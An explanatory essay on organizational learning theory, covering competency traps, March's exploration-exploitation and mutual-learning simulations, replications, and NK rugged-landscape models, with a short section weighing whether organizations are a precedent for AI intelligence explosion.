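# Competency traps and the innovator's dilemma: do self-improving organizations lose the ability to improve, and would AI systems?

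## How organizations improve themselves, and what losing that ability would mean

Organizational learning is the process by which an organization changes what it does in response to its own results. It usually makes the organization better at its work, but several theories hold that learning well from its own record also makes an organization worse at learning anything new. The best-known versions are the competency trap, in which practice keeps an organization attached to an inferior method, and the innovator's dilemma, Clayton Christensen's account of why well-run firms lose their markets to newcomers. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that adaptive systems in general rot. If he is right, AI systems that train on their own output or rewrite their own code might also decline. But many firms stop improving for reasons unrelated to their ability to learn, and a test of these theories has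 to exclude those cases first.

### Routines, targets and search

The standard account goes back to Richard Cyert and James March. Their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) replaced the profit-maximizing firm of textbook economics with one that has limited information, settles for results that are good enough, and looks for something better mainly when results disappoint. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviewed the research that followed and described organizations as learning by storing experience in routines.

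Organizations store what they have learned in routines, which are repeatable ways of doing things. The term covers rules, procedures, technologies and strategies, as well as the shared beliefs that support them. A restaurant's recipe card is a routine, and so is a bank's rule that two people must approve a large loan. New staff at the bank follow the rule without having lived through the bad loan that prompted it, so the lesson outlasts the people who learned it. Levitt and March write that routines preserve the lessons but not the history. Someone who inherits a rule without its reasons will struggle to notice when those reasons no longer apply.

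An organization's routines change in two ways. Through trial and error, it uses a routine more after it succeeds and less after it fails. Through search, it looks through a pool of alternative routines and adopts better ones when it finds them. How quickly it finds them depends on how many good alternatives are in the pool, how hard the organization looks, and in what direction.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes the usual assumption that organizations search less for better options when the best one they know beats a target, and more when it falls short. For example, an airline that wants 85 percent of its flights to leave on time would review its boarding procedure at 79 percent but not at 88 percent. Cyert and March added that the search starts close to the symptom and the current way of working, so it tends to find refinements before replacements.

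The target itself moves, typically following some average of past results, and its speed affects what the organization learns. If it tracks performance closely, hitting or missing it becomes almost a matter of chance. If it barely moves, the organization can count itself successful for years and credit whatever it was doing at the time. Levitt and March call both outcomes superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions affected the results.

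For all that, organizations do learn, and the cleanest evidence comes from factories. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labor cost of an airframe fell in a regular way as the total number built rose. If C₁ is the labor cost of the first airframe and Cₙ that of the nth, then approximately

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

where a is a constant. Later studies fitted the same curve to many other products, with learning rates that varied a lot between industries. Take a = 0.32 as an illustration. Each doubling of total output then cuts the labor cost by about 20 percent. The first doubling takes one more airframe and the tenth takes 512 more. So a plant that follows the curve perfectly improves more and more slowly, airframe by airframe, with nothing wrong with it at all. Anyone who infers a lost ability to learn from a flattening cost chart will find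 lost ability everywhere.

### Exploitation and exploration

March divided what an organization does with its resources into exploitation, which means refining and using methods already known to work, and exploration, which means trying methods whose value is not yet known. A bakery is exploiting when it adjusts its oven schedule to waste fewer loaves, and exploring when it gives shelf space to a gluten-free range without knowing whether anyone will buy it.

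An organization needs both to explore new methods and to exploit the ones it has. If it only explores, it pays for many half-developed ideas and gets good at none of them. If it only exploits, it ends up with a method it can't refine much further, even though a better one exists elsewhere. But exploring and exploiting compete for the same money, working hours and managers' attention. For example, testing a new dough leaves a baker less time to get faster at making the old one.

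Exploitation has a built-in advantage in this competition because its results come sooner, more reliably and closer to the people who did the work. Suppose the bakery earns $10,000 a month from its standard bread. A new range would take over the same ovens, with a 30 percent chance of earning $15,000 a month and a 70 percent chance of earning $6,000, and a one-month trial would show how much it earns. The expected income in the trial month is $8,700, so judged on that month alone, the trial has an expected loss of $1,300. Over a year, if the bakery keeps the new range when it works and goes back to bread when it does not, expected income is $135,200, against $120,000 without the trial. The trial is well worth making, even though there is a 70 percent chance that it fails and leaves the bakery $4,000 poorer at the end of the year than if it had never tried.

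An owner who learns from a short record of experience will therefore most likely learn to stop experimenting, even if their reasoning is sound. Practice then makes them more skilled at the old method, which increases its advantage over new ones. This is how a competency trap begins. Levitt and March also observe that experiments often benefit the firms that copy the successes more than the firm that ran them, so a level of exploration that suits a whole industry may be too expensive for any one firm.

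Organizations often keep exploring by accident. Among the causes, Levitt and March list spare resources, new recruits who have not fully absorbed the rules, errors in measuring performance, and managers whose past promotions have left them overconfident. Expert systems, the rule-based AI of the 1980s, worried them a little. They thought these systems would make learning harder by retrieving an organization's routines more reliably than people do, which would remove the lucky experiments that unreliable retrieval produces.

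### Three reasons a firm stops improving

Suppose a firm's costs have stopped falling and its new products are no better than its old ones. Good ideas in its field may be running out, so the same amount of searching finds fewer of them. Or customers, prices, technology or the law may have changed, so that routines suited to the old conditions no longer work well. In either case, the firm could still be as good at learning as before. The remaining possibility is that its capacity to improve has fallen. Capacity to improve here means how much a system's performance rises for a given effort when it faces a new problem or changed conditions.

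There is some theoretical reason to expect that this capacity can decline. Levitt and March treat learning as a skill that an organization gains through use. They suggest that an organization powerful enough to ignore its competitors could practise learning less, get worse at it, and eventually be unable to cope with conditions it cannot control, but they cite no measurement of this.

All three explanations produce the same flat line, so the line does little to show which is correct. The same problem arose in an argument about science in *Superintelligence 5*, an October 2014 thread in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A contributor posting as PhilGoetz estimated that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organized, which he thought leaves researchers unable to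 absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues find. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how experiments in the field had become harder. The first experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, needed a sheet, a surface to put it on and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment needed a stack of graphene and boron nitride layers, wires in exact positions, and the removal of the surface underneath without damaging the layers or wires.

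PhilGoetz's figure was unpublished and depended on which lists of advances he chose, so it deserves little weight. A participant made the more useful point that every explanation offered was consistent with the facts everyone had. The cause of a decline in output per unit of effort cannot be identified from the decline alone. The two comparisons most useful for finding the cause are how newcomers fare on the firm's old problem or in its changed market, and how the firm fares on a new problem.

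| Explanation | Newcomers in the firm's field | The firm on a new problem, at equal effort |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas are running out | They gain little either | It gains as much as it used to |
| The world changed | Those who start from the new conditions gain quickly | It gains as much as it used to |
| Capacity to improve has fallen | They gain quickly where the firm does not | It gains less than it used to, or less than comparable newcomers |

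Newcomers can outperform an established firm either because the world has changed or because the firm has lost its ability to improve, so their success alone doesn't show which happened. The timing of the firm's troubles helps to tell the two apart. If the world changed, the troubles began with some outside event, and the firm still does its old job as well as ever by the old standard. A firm that has kept its ability to improve will start improving again once it puts real effort into the new conditions, and this is the decisive test.

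The hard part of this test is establishing "equal effort," because a firm that is meeting its target stops searching, and from outside it looks much like a firm that has lost the ability to search. If improvement resumes after a bad year or a raised target, the firm had merely stopped trying. A fair comparison also includes all the newcomers that entered the market and failed, because the ones people remember are the ones that survived. And the new problem has to be about as hard as the problems the firm used to solve.

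More than one explanation can be true at once, and stable conditions can hide the loss of a firm's ability to improve for a long time. While the problem stays the same, a firm that can still learn may get the same results as one that can only repeat a polished routine. The difference appears when something outside the firm changes, possibly years after the loss, and people then blame only that change.

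### The argument from organizations to AI

The question matters for AI because some writers treat organizations as a precedent for self-improving machines. In the forecast known as an intelligence explosion, a machine able to improve its own design uses each improvement to make the next, and so rises very quickly beyond human ability. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, have answered that organizations are already systems of this kind. Economists routinely model organizations as having preferences, and organizations achieve things that no individual could. They also try to improve their own thinking by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. On this view, an oil company's inability to compose music does not count against its intelligence, because music is irrelevant to its goals. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk,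 supports a limited form of the claim. It describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, able to design every part of a smartphone at once, but adds that no number of staff could write an operating system in a minute and that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have arrived at general relativity.

No organization, however, has improved explosively. A participant in a reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that the case for an AI explosion makes no mention of software and so seems to apply just as well to organizations. Anyone who expects an explosion only from AI therefore has to name a relevant difference between the two. The participant thought such differences were fairly easy to find, and *Superintelligence 5* lists candidates from Bostrom's book, including that people could copy a digital mind exactly and edit it easily without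 destroying the original. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that in billions of years no recursive process on Earth has run completely out of control, because each has met some limit, although AI could be the first exception. The question for organizations is therefore which limit they met. A shortage of good ideas would also hold back an AI system working in the same field, but a limit that comes from staff turnover or office politics might not.

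## March's simulated organization and the competency trap

In a competency trap, an organization gets better results for now from an inferior method it has practised well than from a superior one it hasn't practised. Levitt and March trace the trap to two kinds of learning that happen at once. An organization learns which methods to use, and it gets better at the ones it uses. Its results therefore depend on both the quality of the method and the skill of the staff, and a manager who looks only at the results can't separate the two.

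Suppose an architecture office can draw its plans with either of two programs. At full skill, the staff would finish 10 plans a month with program A and 15 with program B. They have used A for years and are at 0.9 of full skill with it, but only 0.4 with B. They therefore finish 9 plans a month with A and would finish 6 with B. Each month of using a program closes a fifth of their remaining gap to full skill with it. The table compares an office that stays with A and one that switches to B.

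| Month | Plans with A | Plans with B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 9.20 | 7.80 | 18.20 | 13.80 |
| 3 | 9.36 | 9.24 | 27.56 | 23.04 |
| 4 | 9.49 | 10.39 | 37.05 | 33.43 |
| 5 | 9.59 | 11.31 | 46.64 | 44.75 |
| 6 | 9.67 | 12.05 | 56.31 | 56.80 |

An office that always picks the program with the higher current output never opens B, and its output levels off at 10 plans a month. Two months of practice would lift B's output to 9.24, above the 9 that A gives at the start. Three months would lift it to 10.39, above A's limit. By the end of the sixth month, an office that switched to B has finished more plans in total than one that stayed with A.

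A one-month trial of B doesn't help, because output with B is then only 7.8, and a manager who compares that with 9 for A goes back to A. The trap also becomes harder to escape with time. At the start, a two-month trial is long enough for B to overtake A. If the office first spends two more months on A, output with A reaches 9.36, and a two-month trial of B is no longer long enough.

Levitt and March point out that the trap is less likely to hold when the new method is much better than the old one. In this example, B would need a ceiling above 22.5 plans a month for the office to prefer it unpractised. Fast learning can weaken the trap or strengthen it. If the staff closed half the skill gap each month instead of a fifth, one month would bring B to 10.5 plans, enough for the office to prefer it. But an office that is quick to decide which program is better will drop B before anyone has become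 good at it. Levitt and March cite the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline car engine as familiar cases of a whole society keeping a technology that may be far from the best.

Experimenting more and planning further ahead help less against the competency trap than one might expect. Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, showed that a bias against methods that improve with practice persists even when learners explore substantially and plan ahead. Even a learner that balances exploration and exploitation optimally comes to prefer options that start well and get worse over options with the same expected value that start badly and get better.

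Denrell and Le Mens attribute this to an asymmetry in learning, where learners correct their overestimates but can leave their underestimates uncorrected. Suppose an employer has two trainees who would be worth the same to it over their careers, one who starts strongly and fades, and one who starts weakly and improves. The employer keeps the strong starter, sees the fading and lowers its opinion. It lets the weak starter go, so it never sees the improvement that would raise its opinion. More patience would catch some trainees who improve late, but trials cost money, a truly bad trainee also starts weakly, and even the best policy has to give up on a weak starter at some point. An architecture office that knew the numbers in the table would switch to B at once, but one that has to judge B by its early output may drop it without making any error of reasoning.

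### Short-sighted learning

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, treat the competency trap as one case of a more general tendency of learning to favor what is close at hand. They describe three ways organizations are short-sighted: they overlook distant times, distant places, and failures.

The neglect of distant times leads most directly to the trap. An organization improves the skills it uses while its other skills decay, and the decay takes longer to show than the improvement. A firm can try to protect itself by stockpiling knowledge it might need later. But nobody can say exactly which knowledge the firm will need until the need arises, and by then it is too late to acquire it.

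Levinthal and March use "distant places" to mean the larger system around whoever is learning. In one of their examples, a weapons manufacturer faces a shrinking US military budget, and its operating managers may respond by finding foreign armies to buy the same products. This solves the managers' own problem but relieves the pressure on the firm to reconsider what it makes. The same conflict exists between a firm and the economy. A firm that can't adapt may die, and the economy may be better off because new firms with newer skills take its place.

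Organizations overlook failures because learning makes failures less common. A firm that sticks to work it does well rarely fails, and it promotes people with records of success that are partly due to luck. The people who decide which risks to take therefore have the experience that most understates those risks. When an event is rare, experience can make people too confident or not confident enough. Most nuclear safety engineers become overconfident because they never see a disaster. Most scientists never make a major discovery, so they underrate their chances of making one.

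Learning can also trap an organization in too much exploration. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them. Organizations also lower their targets more slowly than they raise them. A firm can therefore abandon each new idea before it has had time to work, try another, and fail again. Levinthal and March call this the failure trap. The firm can escape it by finding an exceptionally good alternative or by quickly lowering its target. An organization can escape the competency trap by quickly raising its target, because then 9 plans a month counts as failure and the office starts to search. Misleadingly good news about the value of experiments would also lead the office to search.

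Economists had already argued that established firms explore too little because they don't want to make their own products obsolete. Levinthal and March argued that the quicker, clearer feedback from familiar methods is enough to shift effort toward refinement, even when a new method threatens none of the firm's sales.

### Fifty people and a handbook

These accounts treat the organization as a single learner. In 1991, March built a computer simulation to study the learning inside an organization. In the simulation, individuals learn from the organization's official beliefs, and those beliefs change to follow the best-informed individuals.

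Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. One of them might be whether customers care more about price than about speed. The organization has 50 members and a "code" of accepted beliefs, which works like a company handbook. On each fact a member believes 1 or −1 or has no opinion, recorded as 0, and at the start the three are equally likely. The handbook starts blank, with 0 for every fact. Two kinds of learning then go on in every period:

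1. Members learn from the handbook. Wherever it takes a position that differs from a member's own, the member adopts that position with probability p₁, the socialization rate.
2. The handbook learns from the members who know more than it does, meaning those whose beliefs match reality on more facts overall. If most of this superior group disagrees with the handbook about a fact, the handbook switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number in the group who disagree with the handbook minus the number who don't.

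With p₂ at 0.5, for example, a majority of one changes the handbook half the time, and a majority of three changes it 87.5 percent of the time.

Nobody in this organization ever observes reality. The superior members know more in total, but nobody can tell which of their beliefs are true, so their mistakes enter the handbook along with their knowledge. The handbook still improves because a majority can be right more often than its individual members. Suppose nine members each have opinions that are right 60 percent of the time. If they formed those opinions independently, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. That advantage disappears as members come to agree, because nine people who have all copied the same page of the handbook are right only as often as that page is.

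March ran each version of the model 80 times. As long as reality and the membership stay fixed, the members' beliefs eventually all match the handbook, and nothing changes after that. The model's settings determine how many of those shared beliefs are true.

Organizations whose members adopt the handbook slowly end up knowing more. The best results by far come when the handbook is updated quickly and members learn from it slowly. Copying the handbook helps an individual, because it is consistently more accurate than the average member. But the handbook can be updated only from beliefs that differ from it, and each time members copy it, they give up some of those beliefs.

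Suppose the handbook has a false entry and five members hold the true belief. If p₁ is 0.9 and the entry stays unchanged for two periods, there is a 95 percent chance that all five will have given up that belief. If p₁ is 0.1, each member still has an 81 percent chance of holding it. Once the last member converts, the organization cannot recover the true belief, because no copy of it exists.

March also tried mixing fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1). For any given average rate, a mixed organization ended with more knowledge than one where everyone learned at that rate. Before the organization settles, the slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge and the fast learners get most of the benefit, while slow learners gain nothing from having fast colleagues. This creates an incentive problem, because a member who can choose has no reason to learn slowly, however much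 that helps everyone else.

Newcomers are another source of disagreement. In a further version of the model, each member leaves with probability p₃ per period, and a recruit with random beliefs replaces them. Recruits know less than the people they replace, so turnover always lowers the average member's knowledge. It also makes the handbook worse when members absorb it slowly. When they absorb it quickly, a moderate amount of turnover improves the handbook, because it already contains what the veterans know, while a recruit is occasionally right about something it has wrong. Software that rewrites itself has no staff to replace, but it can draw variety from an archive of its earlier versions.

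### When reality changes

The version of the model in which reality changes is the most important for whether an organization can lose its ability to improve. March let each fact flip to its opposite with a small probability p₄ per period. If p₄ is 0.02 and nobody leaves, the handbook's knowledge rises to a moderate level, then declines until its entries are no better than guesses, and fluctuates randomly after that. If p₄ is still 0.02 but turnover is 0.1, which replaces about five of the 50 members each period, knowledge stays at a moderate level.

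The decline happens because the members come to agree. The handbook is updated only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than it is. Once everyone shares its beliefs, no member is more accurate, so the handbook stops changing while the facts keep flipping. Its advantage over guessing then shrinks by 4 percent a period, halving about every 17 periods. March notes that the damage begins before agreement is complete, as soon as the organization corrects its beliefs more slowly than the facts change.

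March's simulated organization loses its capacity to improve when it reaches complete agreement, which it does by following its own learning rules. The loss occurs even if the facts never change, but a stable world hides it by making the organization look well informed. Flipping facts expose the loss without causing it. If the organization faced 30 entirely new facts, it would learn nothing about them, whereas 50 random recruits with a blank handbook would begin to improve immediately.

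The protection that newcomers give depends on how the organization chooses them. In March's model, recruits arrive with random beliefs. He warns that turnover would contribute much less to exploration if the organization chose recruits who already agreed with the handbook. His model also suggests that in a changing world, an individual does best with a secure job in an organization where other people come and go. He therefore expects members to press for tenure for themselves while restricting it for others.

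### Why reliability can lose a race

March's second model is about competition between organizations and omits their internal workings. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution, and only first place counts. One organization faces N rivals, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If its distribution were the same as theirs, it would win with probability 1/(N + 1). March asked how changes in its mean and variance alter that probability.

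Against a single rival, only an organization's mean performance matters. Variance matters more as the number of rivals grows, and the mean becomes irrelevant as that number approaches infinity. For example, experience might raise an organization's mean performance from 0 to 0.3 and lower its standard deviation from 1 to 0.7. Its chance of beating one rival then rises from 50 percent to about 60. Against 100 rivals, it has to beat the best of them, which will typically score about 2.5, and its chance of reaching that score falls from roughly 1 in 160 to 1 in 1,200.

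Learning through training and standard procedures often improves the average result and removes the extremes. March thought computer-based analysis might do the same. More data and more detailed analysis would increase the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality. This would reduce the risk of finishing last, but it might also reduce the chance of finishing first. By the same logic, several independent projects can have an advantage over a single coordinated one, even though their average result is worse.

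An established firm can therefore lose its lead while it is still improving and able to learn. If there are enough newcomers, the best of them will sometimes beat it by luck. In the model, competition also works against the competency trap. Weaker competitors have little hope of winning on average performance, so they do best by taking risks. This pushes stronger competitors to take risks too, which sustains exploration when there are many competitors.

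### Replications and extensions

March's article didn't include the program that produced its results, and other researchers have found the model hard to reconstruct from the text. Mitomi, in *R program of March's (1991) mutual learning model*, calls the article's description vague because it uses so little mathematical notation. *Replicating agent-based models* reports disparities between the published text and the program. One puzzle is that the article defines the handbook's knowledge as the proportion of reality it represents correctly, which would put guessing at one half, yet describes knowledge that has fallen to the level of chance as having declined to 0. Rodan (2005), who had March's original code, subtracts wrong beliefs from right ones in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, and guessing does score zero on that scale.

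The sharpest dispute is about slow learning. Takahashi (1998), in *Organizational Routine and Intraorganizational Ecology*, argued that March had the conclusion backwards because he mistook runs that had locked in without reaching equilibrium for runs that had reached it. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, later showed that March had left out the two ends of the range of socialization rates. When these are included, there is an optimal rate for knowledge, and very slow learning causes frequent lock-ins. This can happen under March's rules because, if members hardly ever learn from the handbook, it soon becomes more accurate than any of them, leaving no better-informed members to update it from. Shimura (2005), in *マーチの相互学習モデルについて*, found that the learning rates affected only the speed of convergence, but the simulated organization was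 very small, so this is weak evidence against March.

Rodan reproduced March's original results before extending the model. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) derived exact solutions for the simplest cases of a simplified version of the model, and these agreed well with simulations. The safest reading is that members can absorb the handbook too fast or too slowly, and that the best speed depends on the organization's other sources of disagreement.

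Rodan's own experiments support that reading. In his version, the best level of turnover raised knowledge by an average of 8 percent in a stable world and 42 percent in a changing one. In the changing world without turnover, the organization ended with no knowledge, which confirms March's most important result. But Rodan also found that fast socialization was better than slow once turnover exceeded about 3 percent per period in the stable world and 10 percent in the changing one, because recruits kept bringing in new beliefs and the organization gained from passing on the good ones quickly.

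He also let members experiment by setting a belief at random, and compared three rules for when they could do so. The strictest rule allowed experiments only where the handbook contained no belief, another allowed them only where the member had no belief, and the loosest allowed them anywhere. The loosest rule worked best, and in a changing world it was the only one that sustained learning.

The strict rule directs effort to questions the organization hasn't answered, but an organization soon has an answer to almost everything. In one stable-world setting with fast socialization, the rule allowed only about one in 150 attempted experiments. Nobody could recheck settled questions, even though old answers become wrong when the world changes. Unrestricted experiments also did harm, because members who experimented too often discarded true beliefs.

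Organizations can also preserve disagreement by how they divide people into groups. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the handbook and let people copy colleagues who were doing better than they were. Each person was linked to six others in a small group. Reality had 100 facts in bundles of five, and a person scored points for a bundle only by getting all five right. A single correct change therefore often added no points, which creates local optima. Fang and colleagues then randomly rewired a share of the links to cross between groups.

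Average performance was highest when about 10 percent of links were random links between groups, and it declined as that share rose. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average was only 36.7 out of 100, because a good early solution spread through the whole organization before anyone had found a better one. Completely isolated groups scored close to zero because they kept their variety but could not pass on what they found. The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, reports that moderate linking stayed best as the complexity of the problem, the pace of change and the rate of turnover varied.

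### If somebody could look

The collapse in March's model depends heavily on the assumption that nobody observes reality. Real organizations get some evidence from outside, such as sales figures, complaints and failed tests, and the model can be used to estimate the effect of a little of it. Suppose everyone agrees with the handbook until one member sees evidence that corrects one of her false beliefs. She now knows more than the handbook and is the only member of the superior group. In each period the handbook adopts her belief with probability p₂, and if it doesn't, she gives the belief up with probability p₁. With p₂ at 0.5, her discovery enters the handbook about 91 percent of the time when p₁ is 0.1, and about 53 percent of the time when p₁ is 0.9.

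So even an organization that indoctrinates its members very quickly would keep about half of what they discovered, and a steady trickle of such discoveries would prevent the slide to guesswork. March's result applies to a closed system, without newcomers, experiments or observation. A real organization comes close to that only on questions its daily work never tests, or where the evidence is too ambiguous to change anyone's mind. When a product fails, for instance, managers may not be able to tell from the sales figures whether the price, the design or the timing was wrong. A simulation can't establish how often real organizations get into this position. That requires records of actual organizations, such as Illinois banks.

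In another respect, the model makes learning too easy. It assumes the organization can identify without error the members who know more than the handbook, which no real organization can do. Rodan had the organization sometimes use length of service instead of knowledge to choose who shapes the handbook. In a stable world, occasionally choosing by seniority did little harm, because long-serving members did know more. In a changing world, learning fell steadily as the organization relied more on seniority. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization could not learn even in a stable world.

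## Search on a rugged landscape

In March's simulation, each belief is right or wrong on its own, but a firm's choices usually affect each other's value. For example, training a sales force may be worth more in a firm with many products than in a firm with few. A firm can therefore arrive at a design that no single change improves, even though a better design exists elsewhere. Theorists call such a design a local optimum, or peak. They picture each design as a place on a map, with its performance as the height of the ground there, and call a set of designs with many peaks a rugged landscape.

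### The NK model

The standard model of rugged landscapes comes from biology. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*, treated evolution as a walk in which each step changes one gene and natural selection keeps the change if it helps. Applied to firms, the model has N yes-or-no choices, so a string of N ones and zeros describes a firm's design, and there are 2^N possible designs. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the firm's performance. That number depends on the choice itself and on K of the other choices, and a computer draws a new random number for every combination of those K + 1 settings. The fitness of a design is the average contribution:

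F = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

At K = 0, the better setting for each choice does not depend on the others, so a firm can settle them one at a time, and the landscape has a single peak. At K = N − 1, every choice affects every other, and changing one redraws all N contributions. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2016) gives the correlation between the fitness of two designs that differ in one choice as 1 − (K + 1)/N. This correlation falls to zero at K = N − 1, where a firm's present performance does not help predict the performance of similar designs.

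When K = N − 1, the fitness values of different designs are independent and random. Each design has N neighbors, one for each choice the firm could change, and it is a peak if its fitness is higher than all of theirs. The chance of that is 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 designs is equally likely to have the highest fitness. There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 315 for 12 choices.

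A small example shows how a firm gets stuck. A furniture shop has three choices: whether to sell flat-pack furniture, whether to move to a large store out of town, and whether to have customers collect their own goods from the shelves. It starts with "no" to all three, written 000. Here N = 3 and K = 2, so the value of each choice depends on the other two.

| Design | Fitness | Where the best single change leads |
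|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 001 | 0.55 | Nowhere better (a peak) |
| 010 | 0.50 | 110 |
| 100 | 0.70 | Nowhere better (a peak) |
| 011 | 0.45 | 111 |
| 101 | 0.50 | 111 |
| 110 | 0.60 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.90 | Nowhere better (the highest peak) |

A shop that always makes the best single change switches to flat-pack furniture, reaches a fitness of 0.70 and stops. The best design is two changes away, and either change alone would lower the shop's fitness, to 0.60 for the large store or 0.50 for self-service. If the shop had started with the large store, the smallest of its three possible improvements, it would have moved on to 110 and then to the best design, 111.

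How much a firm loses by getting stuck on a local peak depends on the landscape. Reia and Fontanari examined one landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 that had 296 peaks. The average local peak had 81 percent of the best design's fitness, and the average design had 60 percent, so a typical peak was about halfway between an average design and the best one. Peaks are worse in very large systems where every part affects every other part. Fitness is then an average of so many independent numbers that a design and its neighbors all score close to one half, and even the best of them is barely better than a random design.

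### Founding designs and changed environments

Levinthal (1997) brought the model into the study of organizations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. He placed 100 organizations at random on landscapes with ten choices and K set to 0, 1 or 5, and let them adapt. In local search, an organization considers changing one choice at a time. In a long jump, it considers a completely different design from anywhere on the landscape. Bisilkas repeated these runs in a later conference paper with the same main title and got closely matching results. The table gives the average number of different designs still in use at the end of his simulations.

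| K | Local search | Long jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 4.48 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 13.2 |

All 100 organizations end up with the same design if their choices don't interact, but if the choices do interact, each organization climbs the peak nearest its starting point and stays there. Levinthal concluded that an organization's founding design has a lasting effect on its later design. Two firms in the same industry can therefore differ for decades because they started differently, even if both have taken every improvement they could see.

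Long jumps reduce this variety because they let an organization leave a poor peak, but they are less likely to help as the organization improves. Ten choices allow 1,024 designs, so a random jump has about a 10 percent chance of finding a better design if the current one ranks 101st, and about a one in a thousand chance if it ranks second. This is probably why long jumps left slightly more than one design at K = 0, since a few organizations had still not found the only peak. Local search gains steadily and then stops for good, whereas an organization that keeps jumping can always improve in principle but may wait a very long time.

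The interactions matter most when the environment changes. Suppose the furniture shop's three choices did not interact, and each contributed 0.9 at its better setting and 0.3 at its worse one. The best design would score 0.9. If customers' tastes then reversed the value of one choice, the score would fall to 0.7, and changing that choice would bring it back to 0.9. In the first table, the choices do interact. Suppose the shop is at 111, and new conditions lower that design's score to 0.65 and raise the score of 001 to 0.95. Changing any one choice from 111 still lowers the score, so the shop stays at 0.65, even though changing the first two choices together would raise it to 0.95.

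In Levinthal's simulations, tightly coupled organizations, whose parts strongly affect each other, failed at high rates when the environment changed. Their survival was strongly associated with a successful "reorientation," a change of many features together. Loosely coupled organizations did not depend on reorientations because they could adapt one step at a time. The failures don't guarantee that good designs replace bad ones, since competition can eliminate firms that would have done better in the long run.

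### The pattern of the interactions

K measures how many interactions there are but not which choices they connect. With 12 choices and K = 2, there are 24 interactions and more than 10²⁶ ways to arrange them. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) kept the number of interactions fixed and compared ten types of arrangement that researchers had observed in firms, products and networks or had used in earlier models. Four of these types show the range at K = 2.

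| Pattern | Average number of peaks | Firms reaching the best design by single changes | Gain from considering two changes at once, as a share of the best design's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized: a few choices affect the others | 3.4 | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| Random | 10.7 | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Modular: four separate groups of three | 14.9 | 28.9% | 5.7% |
| Dependent: most choices affect the same few | 129.0 | 3.3% | 6.8% |

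With the same number of interactions, the dependent pattern has 38 times as many peaks as the centralized one. In the centralized pattern, once a firm has made its three core choices, it can find the best setting for each of the other nine separately. The core choices have only eight combinations, so there are at most eight peaks. A budget airline might be close to this pattern if the decision to compete on price settled most of its decisions about meals, seats and airports.

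In the dependent pattern, nine choices would form a smooth slope by themselves, but changing any of them also changes what the few sensitive choices contribute. A laptop has some of this structure if its screen, battery and processor all affect how much cooling it needs. Even a little of this dependence makes search hard. Rivkin and Siggelkow took a landscape with 12 independent choices and one peak, made a single choice depend on all the others, and found that the average number of peaks rose to 58.

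The modular result can be checked by hand. Each group of three is a small landscape with K = N − 1, like the furniture shop's, so it has two peaks on average. Four independent groups combined should average 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 peaks, which is close to the 14.9 in the simulations.

Rivkin and Siggelkow also give a rule of thumb for predicting ruggedness without a simulation. At K = 3, each choice that affected no other choice lowered the number of peaks by about 4, and each choice unaffected by any other raised it by about 20. The numbers of these two kinds of choices explained 89 percent of the variation in peaks across 450 landscapes. New connections between parts can therefore matter as much as new parts. This is relevant to architectural innovation, where a product's components stay much the same but fit together differently.

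The best way to organize a firm also depends on the pattern of interactions. In another experiment, two managers each controlled half of the choices. In a decentralized firm, each manager made whatever change looked best for their own department. In a hierarchical firm, a chief executive chose whichever combination of their proposals was best for the whole firm, including no change. At K = 2, the hierarchical firm did slightly better when interactions were random, and the decentralized firm did clearly better when they followed the dependent pattern. Managers who ignore each other's plans sometimes lower the firm's performance by accident, which can move it off a peak where a chief executive would have kept it.

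Rivkin and Siggelkow then built landscapes from engineers' maps of two real products. In a car brake system with 13 design elements, the size of the front piston affects seven of the other 12. Landscapes with this pattern had 61.2 peaks on average, compared with 53.0 for random patterns with slightly more interactions. For a Kodak cartridge project, the figures were 57.6 and 53.3. Random patterns therefore moderately understate how rugged these two problems are. The contributions were still random numbers, so the results don't show how well any actual brake performs.

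### Objections to the model

Valente argues in *Pseudo-NK* that economists took the NK model from biology without adapting it enough. In the model, two choices either interact or don't, with no degrees in between. Every choice is also yes or no, which distorts quantities such as prices. In binary code 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so raising a price from 15 to 16 would count as changing all five choices. And because the contributions are random, researchers can't build a landscape that reflects what they know about a real problem, such as where its good solutions lie.

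Valente's alternative model allows choices of any size and interactions of any strength, and he reports that it reproduces most, if not all, of the original model's properties. His criticism therefore does little to weaken the main conclusion, that choices which affect each other create traps. But it is a reason not to use the original model to estimate how many real firms are trapped, or how much being trapped costs them.

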